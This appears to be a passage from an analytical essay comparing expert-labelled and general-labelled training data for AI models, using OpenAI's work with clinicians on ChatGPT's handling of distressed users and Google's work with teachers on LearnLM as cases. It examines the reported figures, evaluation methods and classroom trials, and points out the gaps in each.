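None of these studies compared policies trained on a few expert labels with policies trained on many general labels bought for the same budget. Which works better probably depends on the kind of mistakes the annotators make. At the rates Dagens PS reported, a doctor costs about 3.5 to 8 times as much per hour as an average AI trainer. Suppose one doctor's label costs as much as five general ones, the doctor is right 90% of the time, and each general annotator is right 70% of the time. If the general annotators make independent mistakes, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time, and it takes nine of them to match the doctor.

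The result reverses when most annotators make the same mistake. If only 40% of general annotators recognise that the warmly worded answer gives a dangerous dose, a majority of five is right 32% of the time and a majority of nine only 27%, so one pharmacist is more reliable than any number of lay votes. For judging clarity or tone, it may be better to spend the same money on general annotators, who could label five times as many prompts.

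A fair test of expert against general annotators would give both groups the same budget, draw their prompts from the same pool, train a policy on each group's labels, and have independent experts compare the policies without knowing which was which. It should also include a mixed group, in which general annotators label most pairs and experts label only those likely to contain hidden errors.

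## Two cases of experts changing a model's behaviour

OpenAI's work with mental health clinicians and Google's work with teachers both led to changes in products that many people use. Both companies have described what the experts did and how the new models performed, but left out details outsiders would need to tell how much the experts' judgements contributed.

### What the clinicians did

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners had helped improve ChatGPT's responses to people in distress. The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI, such as an attachment to the chatbot that damages a user's relationships with people.

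OpenAI wrote a detailed guide, which it calls a taxonomy, to each topic and had outside experts review its definitions and policies. The guides describe what conversations on each topic look like and which responses are desired or undesired. Each clinician did one or more of four tasks: writing ideal responses, analysing the model's responses, rating the safety of responses from different models, and giving general advice.

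In one of OpenAI's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft above the house are stealing their thoughts. The updated model's reply acknowledges the fear but states plainly that no aircraft can take or insert thoughts. It then offers an exercise to calm the panic and suggests talking to a professional or a friend.

OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5 Instant, on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). In the announcement, OpenAI didn't explain how it used the clinicians' work in training. It could have used the ideal responses for supervised fine-tuning and the safety ratings to train a reward model or check an LLM judge, but it disclosed only that the guides helped it teach the model. It also didn't say how many clinicians did each task, so anywhere from a handful to most of the 170 could have written the ideal responses.

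### Three measures of one update

OpenAI measured the update in real use, in automated tests and through clinicians' ratings:

| Topic | Fall in non-compliant responses in real use | Compliance in automated tests | Fall in undesired responses, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
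| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

A response is compliant if it fully follows the guides. The first two measures compare the update with the August 2025 version of GPT-5, whereas the clinicians, who reviewed about 1,800 responses, compared it with an older model, GPT-4o. Both the automated tests and the clinicians' reviews used difficult conversations, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

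OpenAI's headline claim of a 65–80% reduction comes from its figures for real use, which are hard to verify. Signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, so OpenAI needs an automatic detector to find them. If a detector caught 90% of these messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of all others, then in a million messages it would flag 90 real cases and about 1,000 ordinary ones. About 92% of the flagged messages would be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false alarms and that its estimates of how common these conversations are may change materially.

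OpenAI also published no starting rates, so a 65% fall could mean a change from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. For suicide and self-harm, it attributes the fall to additional safeguards as well as the improved model. It had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, so training may not account for the whole change.

The clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated tests did. On psychosis and mania, the clinicians found a 39% reduction in undesired responses, while non-compliance in the automated tests fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o and the tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5, but this difference is unlikely to explain the gap. If the clinicians had judged the same conversations by the same standard, the new model's rate of undesired responses would have been around 8%, and a 39%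 reduction would put GPT-4o's rate at only about 13%, far below the August GPT-5's 73%. More likely, the clinicians saw harder conversations or objected to responses that the automated tests accepted. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing both kinds of score for the same responses.

### OpenAI's follow-up in 2026

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later project on risks that emerge gradually. A question that seems harmless by itself can be a warning sign if the user talked about suicide in an earlier conversation. In rare, high-risk cases, a separate model now writes a short factual note about the earlier conversation, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time.

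Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create these notes, how much earlier context they should cover and how long ChatGPT should use it. They therefore influenced the system's rules as well as the content of its responses.

In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that spanned several conversations, the improvements were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI again gave no starting rates and reported no clinicians' ratings of the new responses.

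The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false note could make ChatGPT treat an innocent question as a sign of danger. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes in everyday chats, but that test doesn't cover people whose notes are false.

OpenAI describes the clinicians who graded the October 2025 update as independent, but they did the grading as part of OpenAI's own project. In its announcement, OpenAI does not say whether some of them had also written ideal responses or reviewed the guides. An independent clinical evaluation would need psychiatrists who choose their own conversations and criteria. Even then, the result could depend on which psychiatrists took part, since those in Jafari and colleagues' study still applied different standards after practising together.

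### Teachers' principles and conversations

Google's programme began with the broader question of what good tutoring is. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, held workshops in the UK with 60 learners and 34 educators, and interviewed six teachers and academics. They used their conversations with educators to draw up principles such as not giving away solutions too early, asking questions to find out what a learner understands, and noticing when a learner is struggling.

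These principles conflict with the usual idea of a helpful answer. A pupil who wants to finish homework would probably prefer a complete solution to a question about the first step, so training on ordinary preference data could make a model a worse tutor.

The researchers first tried putting the principles into the model's instructions, but most good teaching was too nuanced to describe that way. They therefore fine-tuned Gemini 1.0 on examples from several sources. Teachers, with some help from AI, wrote "golden conversations" that demonstrated particular behaviours. Models also generated conversations by playing both tutor and pupil, and a model turned written solutions to arithmetic problems into dialogues.

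Google had also paid human tutors to teach learners by text chat, but it left these sessions out of the later versions. The sessions were uneven in quality and often went off topic. Human tutors can also rely on a pupil's politeness to keep them answering questions, whereas people feel free to demand an answer from an AI system or leave. The human-written examples were most useful for teaching style, such as when to pause or encourage, while the synthetic ones taught skills such as correcting mistakes.

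Jurenka and colleagues used no preference data in this first version, although they considered reinforcement learning the most promising next step. Several teaching moves can be equally good at the same moment, which makes it hard for experts to agree on the best one. It was also unclear whether teachers or learners should choose.

### Preferences that depend on an instruction

Google's next report, *LearnLM* (2024), avoided a single definition of good teaching because discussions with schools, education companies and others had convinced the team that suitable behaviour varies too much with age, subject and culture. Each training conversation now began with an instruction on how the tutor should behave, such as "do not reveal the answer". The model learned to follow whatever instruction a teacher or developer gave.

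For the preference data, raters labelled the model's responses by how well they followed the instruction. A response that solves the problem immediately may be good under one instruction and bad under another. Because the reward model also receives the instruction, it can learn both judgements without averaging them.

Google trained a reward model on these labels and used it in RLHF. The team found reinforcement learning significantly more effective than fine-tuning on examples, because the preferences captured subtle differences in how a model followed instructions over a long conversation. It mixed the teaching data into Gemini's own fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to keep the model from losing other abilities. In describing the training, the team doesn't report how many preference labels there were or whether the raters were teachers, so it is unclear how much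 the experts contributed at this stage.

### What experts and role-players preferred

The evaluation used 49 scenarios that Google's team wrote with help from education specialists. Educators played pupils and talked to two models under the same instructions, without knowing which was which. More than 200 other education experts then read the conversations and compared the models' tutoring on a seven-point scale.

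These experts preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o by 31%, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11% and to Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13%. These percentages are average preference strengths, not win rates. If 100% means that every expert gave the strongest possible rating, 13% is about 0.4 points on a scale from −3 to 3. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most informative because LearnLM was that model with the teaching data added. LearnLM's responses were a third longer than Gemini's, although the team saw no clear overall relationship between length and perceived quality.

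The educators who had played the pupils noticed less difference. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between it and the other two models. Those who favoured LearnLM were more likely to mention that it challenged them or didn't give answers away. Those who favoured another model were more likely to mention its clarity, conversational style or amount of information, and one educator called LearnLM "a bit patronizing".

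The same split appeared in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025), after Google added LearnLM's teaching abilities to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Experts who read the conversations preferred Gemini to its competitors in 73.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. The figure was 61% against ChatGPT-4o, but the educators playing pupils ranked those two models equally. One of them would have loved ChatGPT-4o "as a lazy student" but thought it a poor tutor. The experts may have recognised good teaching that a pupil would miss, or they may have rewarded methods that a real pupil would find tiresome. The models also differ in much besides their teaching data, so the results can't isolate the effect of that data.

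### Testing against the standard used in training

The two programmes gave experts different roles:

| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Who defined good behaviour | OpenAI, with outside experts reviewing its guides | Google, using educators' principles; later also the teacher or developer who writes the instruction |
| Feedback used | Ideal responses, analyses, safety ratings and advice | Teacher-written conversations, then preference labels |
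| Who judged the responses | Automated graders and clinicians | Educators playing pupils, and other education experts |

In both cases, the standards used to train the model also influenced how it was tested. OpenAI used its guides to teach the model and to define a compliant response in the automated tests. Clinicians from the same network, who had helped to produce HealthBench, also helped to produce tests that OpenAI uses before releases. Google's experts rated tutors on qualities that reflect the original principles, such as encouraging active learning. Google's test scenarios also gave the models the kind of teaching instructions that LearnLM had trained on.

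A test like this can show whether the model learned the standard, but not whether the standard is right or complete. Suppose that before training, 40 of 100 responses violate the standard, and 10 others have a fault it doesn't mention, such as a tone that makes a distressed user stop listening. After training, 8 of 100 violate the standard, but 20 others have the unlisted fault. The test shows an 80% reduction in bad responses, from 40 to 8, but the actual reduction is 44%, from 50 to 28.

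The developer's interests can also influence the standard. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* notes that emotional attachment can make a product more successful, and that a leaked OpenAI strategy paper from January 2025 described interactions with real people as competition for ChatGPT. This gives people outside the company a reason to examine where OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance draws the line, though it doesn't show that OpenAI weakened the guide.

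Google had separate experts read the conversations, which reduced the risk that people would approve of responses because they had helped to write similar ones. Those experts still used Google's scenarios and rubric. Experts who hadn't seen the guides or the rubric might notice other faults, but a stronger test would measure what happens to the people the model is supposed to help.

### Evidence on pupils and patients

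In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the tutoring company Eedi ran a trial of Google's tutor, LearnLM, with 165 pupils aged 13–15 at five UK schools. When pupils got a mathematics question wrong, they received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM in which a human tutor checked every message before the pupil saw it.

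The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's messages with no more than one or two characters changed, and found five factual errors in 3,617 messages. Their most common reason for editing was pace (44.3% of edits). LearnLM sometimes kept asking questions after a pupil had found the answer and wanted to move on. Asking questions is one of the behaviours experts valued in a tutor, but real pupils lost patience with it.

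On the first question of the next topic, pupils who had used LearnLM answered correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for those with hints. The 5.5-point lead over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Because tutors could correct every message, the trial doesn't show how well LearnLM would teach alone.

A larger trial in Sierra Leone tested Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) describes as a product of the LearnLM work. The LearnLM team and its partner Fab AI randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes (1,763 pupils) either to use Guided Learning in half of their lessons for eight weeks or to continue as usual (*Teaching with Gemini*, 2026). An outside organisation, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the mathematics tests,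 so Google's teaching rubric didn't determine the result.

The classes that used Gemini gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (95% interval 0.027 to 0.488). Google equates this with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. At the bottom of the interval, the gain would be about two months. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, the balanced panel had 1,423 pupils, about 81% of those enrolled, and dropping out was unrelated to whether a class used Gemini.

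Pupils who were better at mathematics at the start benefited more. The estimated effect grew by 0.195 for each standard deviation of starting ability, so a pupil one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06. Averaging the expert readers' preferences couldn't have revealed this difference, because no real pupils took part in the conversations the experts read.

The trial tested teacher-planned lessons, pair work, class discussion and Gemini together. No group used a model without the teaching data, so the trial's results can't be used to measure how much the experts' contribution mattered. General chatbots can also help students. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) includes a study in which a ChatGPT group scored 0.40 standard deviations higher on an orthopaedics exam taken without AI help. To isolate the effect of the teaching data,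 researchers would have to compare classes using Gemini with and without it in otherwise identical lessons.

Google has expanded the product while this evidence is still limited. In November 2026, it announced that it was bringing Guided Learning to Google Classroom worldwide (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*). That same month, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Stanford AI Hub for Education, 2026) counted 52 studies of AI's causal effects in education, up from 20 in March, but still called the evidence on pupils and teachers sparse.

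OpenAI's announcements of October 2025 and May 2026 contain no comparable evidence for people in distress. The company measured ChatGPT's responses but didn't report whether users later felt better, sought care or harmed themselves. The Decoder reports that the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard has seen a sharp rise in cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions, but such observations can't show whether the update reduced the problem. A trial would be harder to run than one in a school, because these conversations are rare and private, and researchers couldn't ethically give a suicidal person a model they believed to be less safe. They could still follow consenting users and check whether those ChatGPT refers to a helpline or a doctor make contact.
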